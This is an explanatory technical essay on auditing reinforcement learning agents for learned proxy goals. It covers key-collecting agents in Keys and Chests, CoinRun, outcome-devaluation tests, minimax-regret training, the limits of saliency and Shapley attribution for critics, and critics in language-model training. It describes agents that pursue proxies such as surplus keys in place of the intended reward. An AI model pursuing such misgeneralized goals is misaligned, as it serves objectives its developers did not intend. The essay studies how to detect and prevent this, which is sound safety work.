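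An otherwise empty maze makes the test too easy to fail. With nothing else to do, an agent loses nothing by picking up a key. The auditor therefore needs a detour test, which puts a reward somewhere else in the maze and places the key off the direct route to it. An agent that has no interest in keys will never take the longer way round, except by accident. If the detour adds $n$ steps, the share of the reward that the agent gives up is

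$$1 - \gamma^{n}$$

Langosco and colleagues used a discount rate of 0.999, so a detour of ten steps reduces the value of a reward by about 1%, and a detour of a hundred steps reduces it by about 9.5%. The agent therefore lost almost nothing by making a short detour for a surplus key in the original experiment, so the detour is weak evidence that it strongly valued keys. It lost much more in the inventory episodes, where it gave up chests it could have opened.

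Varying the length of the detour gives a rough measure of how much the agent values the key, but it may not distinguish a value from a routine, because a routine such as "go to any key within ten squares" also depends on distance. Changing the size of the other reward works better. Suppose the training mazes also contain two kinds of coin, one worth 1 and the other worth 5. The same detour sacrifices five times as much reward when the larger coin is waiting. An agent that weighs keys against coins should therefore take the detour less often when the coin is larger, while an agent following a fixed routine should take it equally often in both cases.

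| Explanation | Key off the route to a coin worth 1 | Same maze, coin worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Values keys for themselves | Takes the detour if it is short | Takes it less often |
| Follows a keys-first routine | Takes the detour | Takes it just as often |
| Miscounts chests | Goes straight to the coin | Goes straight to the coin |

Two controls would make the results easier to interpret. The first replaces the key with a neutral object, to test whether the agent detours for keys in particular or for anything colourful. The second keeps the maze the same but makes the key invisible, to measure how often the agent would reach it by chance.

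The same chest-free maze could test the critic too, by comparing its value estimates with and without the key. Langosco and colleagues analysed the critic only for CoinRun, where the proxy was never a means to the reward. Nobody appears to have published an analysis of a critic for Keys and Chests since, where the agent needs keys to open the rewarded chests. We therefore don't know whether the key-collecting agent's critic gives a useless key a high value, or whether only the actor has the habit of collecting keys.

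### Outcome devaluation in animals

Psychologists faced the same problem with rats. A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it wants the food or because pressing has become automatic. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson distinguished the two in 1981 with a procedure called outcome devaluation. They trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food, then made that food unattractive by pairing it with illness, away from the lever. They then gave the rats the lever again but no food, so the rats could not learn anything new about the consequences of pressing. These rats pressed less than rats that had learned to dislike a different food, so their pressing depended on how much they currently valued the food it had earned. Adams later found that rats with much more training kept pressing even after the food was devalued, which indicates a habit.

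A rat with a habit presses a lever because the situation triggers pressing, not necessarily because it values the lever. The keys-first routine is the equivalent for an agent, so persistence alone is poor evidence for intrinsic value.

The procedure can also be used in reinforcement learning, but the results need a different interpretation. An experimenter could start the agent beside a chest, already holding a key, and train it until it learns that chests no longer give reward, then freeze its weights and return it to ordinary mazes. If it immediately collected fewer keys than before, that would be good evidence that it had been collecting them for the sake of the chests.

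If the agent collected as many as before, we would learn much less. In the chain of three states from A to C, training on C alone with no reward would lower C's value to zero but leave A's at 8.1, because A's value would never be updated. Any agent that relies on stored values of this kind will fail a devaluation test, whatever it is pursuing. In a neural network the three estimates share weights, so some of the change might spread to A, but this would depend on the network's features, not on reasoning about means and ends.

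### Goals that outlast their reward

The best evidence that agents can keep pursuing a learned goal after it stops being rewarded comes from *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), which trained agents with PPO to find an object in small mazes. Each object had one of three colours and one of four shapes, such as a red cross or a blue diamond. Reaching the right object gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, while every other step gave −0.1.

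The researchers trained one agent on each of twelve objects. They then copied each agent eight times and trained every copy on a second object. This added 96 two-stage agents to the 12 single-stage ones, for a total of 108. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

To find out what the agents preferred, the researchers placed two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if it reached either. They used 276 pairs, some with a colour or shape that no agent had ever trained on, and ran 100 episodes for each pair. They then summarized each agent's choices with Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. The probability of choosing object A over object B is

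$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

where $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the two scores. A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of being chosen.

Scores like these only make sense if the agent's choices are consistent. An agent that chose crosses over rings, rings over diamonds and diamonds over crosses would have no usable ranking. Brown and Young therefore fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict its choices on the rest. Excluding near-ties, the predictions matched the agent's more frequent choice in an average of 89.73% of held-out pairs, across a larger set of nearly 300 agents, some of which had trained with an unrewarded object in the maze. This figure measures how consistent each agent's preferences were, since the predictions came from the agent's other choices and not from its training history.

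After the second stage, agents still favoured features that had earned reward only in the first. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross kept strong preferences for blue objects and diamonds, and also valued crosses. The pattern held across the two-stage agents when the researchers compared each with agents whose training differed only in the feature in question. An agent's preference for blue therefore came from its earlier training on a blue object, not from a general preference for blue.

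Two further patterns appeared when the goals shared a feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross ended up valuing red more, and it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The agent's existing value for red was mostly enough to find the new goal, so there was little pressure to learn the goal's shape.

Brown and Young propose a model that reproduces all this with a few numbers. It gives each feature a weight, and an object's value is the sum of the weights of its features. Training on a goal raises that goal's value to a fixed target. In a simplified form, where all features are equally easy to learn, the update is

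$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{T - \phi \cdot w}{\lVert \phi \rVert^2}\,\phi$$

where $w$ lists the weights, $\phi$ has a 1 for each feature of the current goal and a 0 for every other feature, and $T$ is the target. The table shows the result with $T = 2$ and all weights starting at zero.

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
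| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the blue diamond is still worth 2, as much as the current goal. The update changes only the features of the current goal, so the second stage leaves blue and diamond unchanged.

The full model also lets some features be easier to learn than others and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. Its average prediction error on agents it had not seen was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for uniform guessing. A version given only the most recent goal had an error of 0.207, so an agent's earlier training matters. A version given both goals but not their order did almost as well as the full model, with an error of 0.155.

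This persistence has limited bearing on whether a value can survive contrary evidence. In the two-stage training, the maze contained only the current goal, so an agent that had learned to seek blue diamonds never met one in the second stage and could not learn that they no longer earned reward. In the model, training with an unrewarded object in the maze lowers the weights of that object's features, so a blue diamond should lose value if it stays in the maze without earning reward.

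A larger limitation is that this study does not test whether agents keep pursuing former means. Blue diamonds were a goal in the first stage, because reaching one produced the reward directly, and were never a step towards anything else. The experiment therefore shows only that agents can keep pursuing a former goal after it stops being rewarded. To test former means, one could train an agent on Keys and Chests, then train it to find coins in mazes without keys, and finally offer it a choice between a coin and a key with no chest present. A second group of agents could do the coin training in mazes that contain useless keys. The step penalty would reduce this group's reward for every detour, so a preference for keys that survived would be much more surprising.

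"Value" also has a narrower meaning in this study than in an audit of a critic, because Brown and Young inferred their scores from what the actor did. Their agents had critics too, and it would be useful to know whether the critics' estimates for blue diamonds stayed high along with the actors' preferences.

### One agent or many

Brown and Young trained one agent per training history, using one random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training, including the network's starting weights). This matters because another group found that changing the seed alone can change what an agent prefers.

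That work started from a variant of the maze game in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the yellow gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way. This seems to show that such agents pursue colour more than shape.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version and evaluated them over more than 10 million episodes. They attribute the preference for colour over shape to agents detecting the goal through one of the image's colour channels, and call the choice of channel arbitrary. Changing only the random seed and retraining could alter an agent's preferences, and a few agents behaved quite unlike the rest. By contrast, Brown and Young found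 that shape usually mattered more than colour in their own mazes.

Their main results average over many agents, so a few unusual random seeds are unlikely to have produced them. The individual examples, such as the agent that went from blue diamonds to red crosses, are less reliable. A finding about one trained agent may not apply to another trained by the same procedure, so an auditor has to examine the agent that will be deployed.

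### Training the proxy away

A developer who suspects that an agent will learn to pursue a proxy could try to prevent this in training instead of diagnosing it afterwards. The easiest method is to include some levels in which pursuing the proxy doesn't achieve the goal. Langosco and colleagues did this in CoinRun by moving the coin to a random place in a fraction of the training levels. When they moved it in just 2% of levels, which would be about 2,000 of their usual 100,000, agents were much less likely to run past the coin, and higher fractions helped more.

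The figure with these results includes a baseline policy that acts as if the coin were invisible and hits it only by accident. Without this baseline, a reader might mistake accidental contact for pursuit. Agents that had never seen a moved coin missed the coin less often than the baseline did, which suggests that seeing it attracted them somewhat, although they generally ignored it.

Small variations in every level can be less effective than large variations in a few levels at stopping agents from relying on a proxy. In the cheese maze, the same team placed the cheese at random within a square region at the top right and gradually enlarged the region. The agents kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though the corner had become an imperfect guide to the cheese's location.

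The figure of 2% doesn't carry over to other games. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of "distinguishing levels", in which pursuing the proxy optimally earns less than the maximum reward. In their version of Keys and Chests, these are the mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests. Ordinary training kept producing key collectors until these mazes made up about 10% of the total. The threshold was also about 10% in a game with cheese in a corner, but about 1% in one with cheese on a dish.

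Rare levels have so little influence because failing them barely lowers the average return. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the proxy and earns nothing on those levels loses at most 0.01 on average, which training may never correct. If 90% of levels are distinguishing after deployment, the same agent could lose as much as 0.9.

Minimax-regret training addresses this by changing which levels the agent trains on. The regret of a policy $\pi$ on a level $\theta$ is the difference between the best possible return on that level and the return the policy gets:

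$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

An automatic adversary searches for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on those. As long as the agent pursues the proxy, its regret is high on distinguishing levels, so the adversary keeps selecting them, even if nobody knows in advance what the proxy is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the lowest achievable, its return on any mix of levels from the same game is within that margin of the best.

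Regret is important here because choosing the levels where the agent gets the lowest return doesn't work. When the adversary in the corner game chose levels that way, it filled about 80% of its store with mazes in which walls made the cheese unreachable. These mazes have a low return but no regret, and the agent could learn nothing from them.

The results depended on how well the adversary could estimate regret. The most capable version stored high-regret mazes, made altered copies of them, and knew the best possible return exactly. It prevented misgeneralization in all three games at every non-zero share of distinguishing levels that the team tested, down to 0.001%. But computing the best return in Keys and Chests required checking 21,600 possible orders of keys and chests for each maze, which would be infeasible for most real tasks.

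A more realistic version estimated the best return from the highest score that any agent had reached on that maze during training. In Keys and Chests, this version did worse than ordinary training. Suppose the best possible return on a maze is 3, but the agent has never scored more than 1 because it wastes time on keys. If it scores 1 again, the estimated regret is $1 - 1 = 0$, although the true regret is 2. The adversary then discards a maze that the agent needs to train on. In the corner game, where reaching the cheese by luck is easier, all the regret methods worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing.

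The regret methods take longer, about 110 minutes per run in Keys and Chests compared with 60 for ordinary training on the same hardware. Running ordinary training for longer doesn't seem to be a good substitute. In the dish game, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training gave less protection than 200 million steps of most regret methods.

All of these methods need a source of distinguishing levels. If the training mix contained none, the adversary could find them only if the researchers let it change the number of keys and chests or move the cheese. Researchers who allow such changes have already partly guessed the problem. The reward must also be correct on the distinguishing levels, which is easy to arrange in a maze but harder when people have to judge the outcome.

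High returns in key-rich mazes would not show whether an agent values keys for themselves. In this version of the game, the episode ends as soon as the agent has opened as many chests as the keys allow. Unless a wall seals something off, the agent is never in a maze with a spare key and nothing left to open. It can therefore learn to open three chests quickly without learning what a key is worth once the chests are open.

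## Tests of the attribution methods themselves

In most environments, building a special level for every pair of features that coincide in training would take too long. Attribution can shorten the list of pairs to test, but only if it usually picks out the features that matter. This is hard to check because nobody knows in advance which features a trained network uses. Researchers have found several ways around this problem, mostly with image classifiers and actors, and their results apply to critics with some adjustments.

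### Randomizing the network

A network's weights hold everything it has learned. If an attribution method gives much the same result after a researcher replaces the weights with random numbers, that result can't depend on what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test methods that produce saliency maps, which are images marking the parts of a picture that most influence a network's output. They randomized the layers of a network that classifies photographs, one block at a time from the output backwards, and compared each new map with the original.

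Plain gradients changed a great deal when the network's weights were randomized, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it traces influence back through the network, barely changed even when every weight was random. Its maps resemble the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no training. An auditor who used this method on a critic could get a clear outline of a coin even if the critic had learned nothing about coins.

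Results were mixed for integrated gradients, which Hilton's team used on the CoinRun critic. After Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of weights, the map still showed the outline of a bird, and the order of the pixels by size of attribution stayed close to the original. But when they included the signs of the attributions, the correlation with the original fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

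Integrated gradients can look the same for a trained network and a random one because the method multiplies each input's distance from the baseline by an average slope. Suppose a picture is black (0) except for a bright coin (5), and the baseline is all black. In a linear network, the background gets an attribution of 0 whatever the weights are, and the coin gets 5 times its weight. A trained weight of 2 gives +10 and a random weight of −2 gives −10, which look the same in a display that shows only the size of each attribution.

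The same multiplication occurs when the features are activations in a hidden layer, as in the CoinRun study. Hilton's team did show whether each attribution was positive or negative, and they checked the buzzsaw feature separately by editing the network. An auditor could also repeat the attribution after randomizing the critic's later layers. If the coin feature still stood out as strongly and with the same sign, on average over many randomizations, its prominence would depend little on what those layers had learned.

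In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training pictures and trained new networks until they had memorized over 95% of the new labels. These networks did no better than chance on new pictures. Yet integrated gradients for a handwritten digit traced the digit, although the signs of many attributions changed, and an analyst could easily have mistaken the map for a real explanation. The equivalent test for a critic would be to shuffle the returns among the training pictures, so that coins no longer predicted the return.

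*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of randomization tests depend on the pictures used. When a picture contains one object on an empty background, almost any method will highlight that object. The paper instead uses pictures with two objects, only one of which determines the correct answer. With these pictures, the maps highlighted the right object and looked different from those of a random network, and even guided backpropagation passed. So the test results for a particular method aren't final, but the warning against judging maps by eye still holds. The paper's findings also suggest testing a critic on scenes with several objects, which CoinRun already provides.

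### Changing the game

Even an accurate saliency map has to be interpreted. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims about game-playing agents, in 11 papers, that were based on saliency maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three were backed by any further experiment.

They then tested three explanations of their own. They trained actor-critic agents on versions of two Atari games that let them edit the game's state. This is better than blurring pixels because the edited picture is one that the game could produce.

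In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and a gap in the wall lets the ball get behind it. The saliency maps highlighted the gap, which fits a popular explanation that agents learn to aim at gaps. If they do, the highlight should move with the gap. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the highlight grew stronger for shifts in one direction and weaker for shifts in the other. When they mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together, the highlight still didn't follow the gap.

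The mirror test is fairer than the test that shifts only the bricks. Shifting the bricks can make the gap easier or harder to hit, so even a perfect critic might change its estimate. Mirroring everything produces an equivalent position, so a critic that valued gaps in general should respond to it in the same way. The maps in the paper's main illustration cover the critic's estimate as well as the actor's choice, so they provide some direct evidence about critics. If the agent aims at gaps only where it usually makes them, the original map may still have been accurate, and the mistake would be in the general explanation.

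Their second game, Amidar, resembles Pac-Man. The maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character, which suggested that the agent used the score to keep track of its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways, such as freezing it or resetting it to zero every few steps. The agent earned different amounts of reward under each change, typically because it died early, so the score did matter, as the maps had suggested. But the highlight on the score hardly changed. The correlation between the change in highlight and the change in reward was between 0.04 and 0.27, so an auditor could not have used the maps to predict which changes would reduce the reward most.

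The third explanation was that the agent watches for nearby enemies, since these seemed to be highlighted more strongly in the maps. Atrey and colleagues found no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance and how strongly it was highlighted, either in 1,000 frames of play or when they moved the enemies.

These are all false leads, which an experiment can expose. A feature that the map leaves out is a worse problem, because nobody thinks to test it. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) compares two agents that control a simulated robot arm. The map strongly highlighted an irrelevant object near the target for one agent but barely marked it for the other. Yet the object reduced both agents' performance by the same amount, more than 70%.

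### What an attribution cannot reveal about nearby changes

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some failures are unavoidable for attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and the usual form of Shapley values have both properties.

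The theorem concerns questions about changes near the current input, such as whether one more key would raise the critic's estimate. Suppose two critics look only at the number of keys. The agent has two keys, and the baseline has none.

| Keys | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic D | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Critic E | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Completeness requires the attribution for two keys to be $1 - 0 = 1$ for both critics, even though a third key would raise critic D's estimate by 0.5 and lower critic E's by 0.5. A positive attribution therefore doesn't imply that more of the feature would raise the estimate. An attribution of zero also doesn't imply that the feature has no effect, since the estimate could rise and then return to its baseline level.

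The general result needs two conditions:

1. The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range that the question is about.
2. The network could be any member of a class rich enough to include functions that behave in any chosen way within that range and then bend elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Under these conditions, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the input and any attribution, some network has both. They construct it by bending the function somewhere between the input and the baseline. The attribution has to include this bend, because completeness makes it account for the whole difference, but the question concerns only what happens near the input. They state the consequence in terms of a test that uses nothing but the attribution:

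$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the test's chance of detecting a behaviour that the network has, and specificity is its chance of correctly reporting that the behaviour is absent. A test that ignored the network and answered "present" 30% of the time would have a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. No test based on attribution alone can achieve a better combination of the two.

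Both figures are for the worst network in the class, and trained networks might be easier. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They used each attribution method to judge whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Integrated gradients and Shapley values performed close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

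The image results are less relevant to an audit than they appear, because each feature was a single pixel. An auditor wants to know about objects such as keys and coins, which cover many pixels, and Hilton's team used hidden features that responded to whole objects. But the theorem extends to groups of features, so using larger features does not remove the problem in principle.

It doesn't contradict the earlier result in which Shapley values separated critics A and B. The auditor there had to choose between only two candidates, whereas a real network could compute any of a vast number of functions.

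An auditor can also avoid the theorem by choosing a baseline that matches the question. If the baseline is the same scene without the key, completeness makes the attribution equal to the change in the critic's estimate when the key appears, which is what the auditor wants to know. But the auditor could get the same number by running the critic on both scenes and subtracting.

Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend querying the network directly as often as necessary. They calculate how many queries this takes if the output can't change faster than the input. Suppose an auditor wants to detect an output change of 0.01 when a single feature changes by up to 0.05. Each random query has at least a $2 \times 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.4$ chance of catching it, so five queries have at least a $1 - 0.6^5$ chance, or about 92%. For ten features that can change together, a chance above 90% takes roughly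 20,000 queries. The number grows exponentially with the number of features, which is why an auditor would want a shortlist of features.

### Features that go together

Correlated features cause a separate difficulty. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" means that the ranking places every feature above or below every other. For example, one CoinRun critic might rely mostly on the coin, and an equally accurate one mostly on the wall. A faithful ranking would put the coin first for one critic and the wall first for the other. A stable ranking would be the same for both, and if it were also complete, it would have to put one feature above the other, which would be unfaithful to one of the critics.

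An auditor of a particular agent needs to know whether that agent's critic relies on the wall, so the attributions don't have to be stable across retrained critics. Averaging over a hundred of them could even hide the answer. But it is hard to tell a real difference between networks from noise in the attribution method. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify heart recordings, compared networks that differed only in their random seed. All of them were accurate, but the correlation between their attribution maps averaged only 0.52. The study suggests that the networks had learned different internal representations, in which case the maps should differ. An auditor could check this for critics by adding and removing the same objects for each one and comparing how their value estimates change. If the estimates changed in the same way but the maps disagreed, the disagreement would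 probably come from the method.

Attribution can also describe a network's calculation correctly and still mislead an auditor about what the agent values. *Explainable AI needs formalization* describes "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical association with the target but still get credit from many popular methods, including Shapley values and integrated gradients. Suppose a critic judges how close a coin is by its brightness, but the lighting varies from level to level. A good critic subtracts the background brightness. The background then gets a negative attribution in bright levels, which an auditor could misread as a preference for the dark, even though lighting has nothing to do with reward.

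### Which output an audit should attribute

So far, "the output" has mostly meant whatever number the network produces. In reinforcement learning it can mean several things, and Beechey and colleagues, who published the first version of their framework in 2023, treat explaining each as a separate task. "Behaviour" is the probability that the agent takes a certain action. "Outcome" is the return its actions lead to, which measures its performance. "Prediction" is an estimate of that return, such as the critic's. They argue that earlier work with Shapley values often confused these and never explained outcomes. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which addresses the amount of computation required, makes the same distinction.

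To explain an outcome, the calculation hides a feature from the agent, which may then act differently and earn a different return. To explain a prediction, it hides the feature only from the forecast, while the agent acts as usual. In the example of the vehicle that follows road signs, the signs also give a distance, which doesn't affect the vehicle's route but would help an observer predict how long the journey will take.

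A useless key can have opposite effects on these quantities. For example, a maze might have no chests, a key off to one side, and a coin worth 1 that the agent can reach on its fifth step. If the agent fetches the key first, it reaches the coin on its eighth step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the direct route is worth $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$ and the detour $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$.

| What the auditor attributes | Contribution of the key if the agent pursues it |
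|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of turning towards the key | Positive |
| Outcome: return actually earned | About −0.18 |
| Prediction by a critic that overvalues keys | Positive |
| Prediction by an accurate critic | About −0.18 |

In the last row, the actor wastes time on keys, so an accurate critic lowers its estimate when a key comes into view. An auditor who attributed only the prediction would find that the key lowered it, and might wrongly conclude that the agent avoids keys.

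An audit for intrinsic value needs to examine both the critic's predictions and the agent's behaviour, because the definition used here requires an agent to value a state and to act on that value. The outcome shows how much reward the agent loses by doing so, which matters to a developer, but a low return alone isn't enough to distinguish an agent that pursues keys from one that is clumsy.

Their default treatment of missing features needs to change for this purpose because it averages over states that the agent visits, and that kind of averaging failed to separate critics A and B. An auditor could instead average over the states the agent visits in mazes with spare keys, or use another definition that the framework allows.

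### Learned rewards with a known right answer

For most trained networks, there is no correct explanation to compare an attribution with. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) came close to having one in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, where they trained networks to predict the reward in games whose reward rule they already knew. Unlike critics, these networks score a single step and don't forecast later reward, but the experiment shows what attribution can find when a network has learned the wrong rule.

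In one small grid, an agent earns 1 when it moves onto a goal block at either the top left or the bottom right. The network receives a picture from before the move and one from after it. The true reward depends on both, because the agent must now cover a block that was visible before. Plain gradients showed that the network relied almost entirely on the second picture. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned a shortcut of outputting 0 if a goal block was visible after the move and 1 if not.

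They tested this with handmade images. When an image had no goal block, the network gave a reward close to 1 instead of 0. When it had two goal blocks, one of which the agent had just reached, the network gave a reward close to 0 instead of 1. With many blocks, the output was well below zero. Attribution had led them to a fault that did not show up on ordinary data, where the network's output closely matched the true reward.

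Predicting the consequences of the fault was harder. In a version of the grid with two goals, the network's outputs were badly wrong, but an agent trained on them did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. The network gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 for every other step, so reaching a goal was still the best choice. Michaud and colleagues point out that the same network would fail disastrously if some object could remove all the goal blocks, because it would reward the agent for touching that object.

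They also studied two Atari games. In Seaquest, the attribution highlighted the displayed score, and removing the score made the predicted reward much noisier. In Breakout, it highlighted the ball, and removing the score changed nothing. The results differed because Breakout updates the displayed score one step after giving the reward, too late to help predict it.

Again, this didn't show how well an agent would learn from the network's predicted reward. In Seaquest with the score visible, an agent trained on the predicted reward scored 712, or 41% of the 1,746 achieved with the true reward. With the score hidden, it got 540, or 58% of 934. Hiding the score, the network's most important feature, did no obvious harm relative to training on the true reward.

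Michaud and colleagues call their methods conservative because the methods flag major differences along with many that don't affect behaviour. A critic audit would probably have the same problem. For example, it could flag a feature that adds the same amount to the critic's estimate in every state, which leaves the ranking of those states unchanged. Michaud and colleagues also found that integrated gradients and Shapley values performed poorly in their setting, and that plain gradients and blurring were more useful. This broadly agrees with Bilodeau and colleagues, who later got better results from simple methods on tabular data.

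### Newer tests and the gap for critics

Research from 2025 and 2026 has added better test methods without overturning the older warnings. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers usually test an explanation by removing the features it marks as critical and measuring how far the agent's performance falls. This test is reasonable for an actor but could fail completely for a critic, because in most designs the finished agent no longer uses its critic. The tester would have to measure how much the critic's estimate changes instead.

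*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) applies this kind of test to networks that plan delivery routes, using both trained and random weights. Disturbing the location with the highest attribution changed the trained networks' decisions in about half of all steps. For one network design, though, this was only about 1.7 times the rate with random weights, so part of what the attribution picked up came from the network's design rather than its training. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and a third method scored almost equally well on the removal tests but highlighted different kinds of feature, so passing such a test doesn't show that an attribution has identified the right features.

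In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) build a system whose workings are completely known. They rewrote the Atari games console as software that gradients can pass through, and their version matches the original emulator exactly on all 64 games it supports. A researcher can use an attribution method to identify which byte of a game's code is responsible for a pixel, then check the result against the actual mechanism. So far they have shown only that this is feasible, with an example that traces the joystick's effect on the screen. A method that works on the console also might not work on a learned critic.

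Tests of this quality on value networks seem to be rare, though existing technology is enough for a useful one. A researcher could train some critics on mazes that include useless keys and others on mazes where every key has a chest, then use matched pictures to establish which critics overvalue keys. Someone who hadn't seen those results could try to sort the critics by attribution alone.

### Attribution as a source of hypotheses

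Attribution is usually defended as a source of hypotheses to test rather than as proof. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps this way, and the grid experiment by Michaud and colleagues is probably the clearest success. The gradients pointed to the second picture, and the researchers guessed a rule and confirmed it with a few handmade pictures. They could not have known which pictures to make from a general worry about shortcuts.

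In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) develop this into a procedure. They add up the attribution over each object's pixels, average it over a fixed set of 50 inputs, and track the result through training. Since the inputs never change, any change in the averages must come from the weights, which deals with part of the edge-detector problem. They also compare agents trained in different conditions, repeat the main results with other attribution methods, and measure behaviour. They accept that attribution alone can't establish whether the policy uses a feature.

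Beylier and colleagues tested the method in Atari games, modified versions of Pong and simulations of human movement. They report that it exposed unintended strategies that the reward had encouraged, and agents that relied too heavily on a redundant sense. These patterns corresponded to differences in the agents' behavior. The same procedure could track how much keys and chests contribute to a critic's estimate, and show whether the key's share keeps growing after the agent has learned to open chests.

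These studies are good evidence that attribution can produce useful hypotheses, but not that it does so reliably, or better than carefully examining the game would. Researchers are more likely to publish hypotheses that held up than ones that failed, and none of the studies gave the same problem to people without attribution maps.

For a shortlist, a false lead is also less harmful than a missing feature, because it only adds one level to the auditor's tests, while a missing feature may mean that nobody ever tests for the goal the agent has learned. The maps for the robot arm had such an omission, and so did the CoinRun display for buzzsaws. An auditor should therefore add to the shortlist anything that regularly appears just before the reward, even if its attribution is close to zero.

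## Evidence from language models

The CoinRun researchers always had a critic to examine. But an auditor of a language model first has to check that one exists, because a widely used reinforcement learning method for these models doesn't use a critic.

### Training with and without a critic

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. The reward usually comes only at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

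PPO trains a critic alongside the model, typically a second copy of the language model that outputs a single number, $V(s_t)$, instead of the next token. Without discounting or reliance on later estimates, the advantage of the token at step $t$ is $R - V(s_t)$, where $R$ is the final reward. Suppose the critic gives an unfinished answer a 30% chance of success and the answer turns out to be correct. The next token gets an advantage of 0.7. A token late in the same answer, when the estimate was already 90%, gets only 0.1.

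Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) replaces the critic with a comparison between answers. The model answers the same prompt several times, and every token in answer $i$ gets the advantage

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_R}{\sigma_R}$$

where $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each token in a correct answer gets about +1.73 and each token in a wrong one about −0.58, whether or not that token made any difference.

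The group's average serves as a value estimate for the prompt, but no network computes it. An auditor can't feed in an altered prompt or a half-finished answer and see how the estimate changes, so there is nothing to attribute. Sampling more answers to the altered prompt would give a new average, but that would measure how often the model actually succeeds, and the auditor is looking for mistakes in a forecast of success.

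Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, say that GRPO and similar methods are popular because training an accurate critic for a large language model is difficult and takes a lot of computing resources. The critic also roughly doubles the memory needed for training, according to Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*.

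### Which models have a critic

Recent training reports describe both approaches. DeepSeek used GRPO to train the specialist models behind its V4 series, then merged them into one. *Li²SAO* (2026) describes GRPO as widely adopted in recent work. But Z.ai (Zhipu AI) went back to PPO with a critic for GLM-5.2, a model it built for long coding and research tasks. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* explains that attempts at these tasks ran so long that the team cut them into pieces, which made it hard to average over a group. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a smaller project that trained a critic for 501 updates before using it in the model's third reinforcement learning run.

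Hou and colleagues developed the method that Z.ai used. It needs only one attempt per prompt, so training doesn't have to wait for the slowest attempt in a group. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, a model trained this way solved 29.8%, compared with 27.0% for an improved version of GRPO and 23.0% before training. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) reports that a method sampling one answer per prompt matched or beat one that samples 16. These reports don't cover the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so an auditor of those models might not have a critic to inspect.

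Even where a critic exists, the auditor has to ask for it before the developers discard it. Qi and colleagues discarded theirs after training. They also gave some of their critics the reference answer to each problem, which the actor never saw. Such a critic may rely on features that the actor cannot detect.

Hou and colleagues start the actor and critic from the same model but train them as separate networks, whereas the CoinRun actor and critic shared their early layers. Because of those shared layers, the CoinRun agent's behaviour changed when Hilton's team edited it to be blind to buzzsaws. Editing a separate critic would leave the actor's behaviour unchanged, so an audit of these critics can't use that check.

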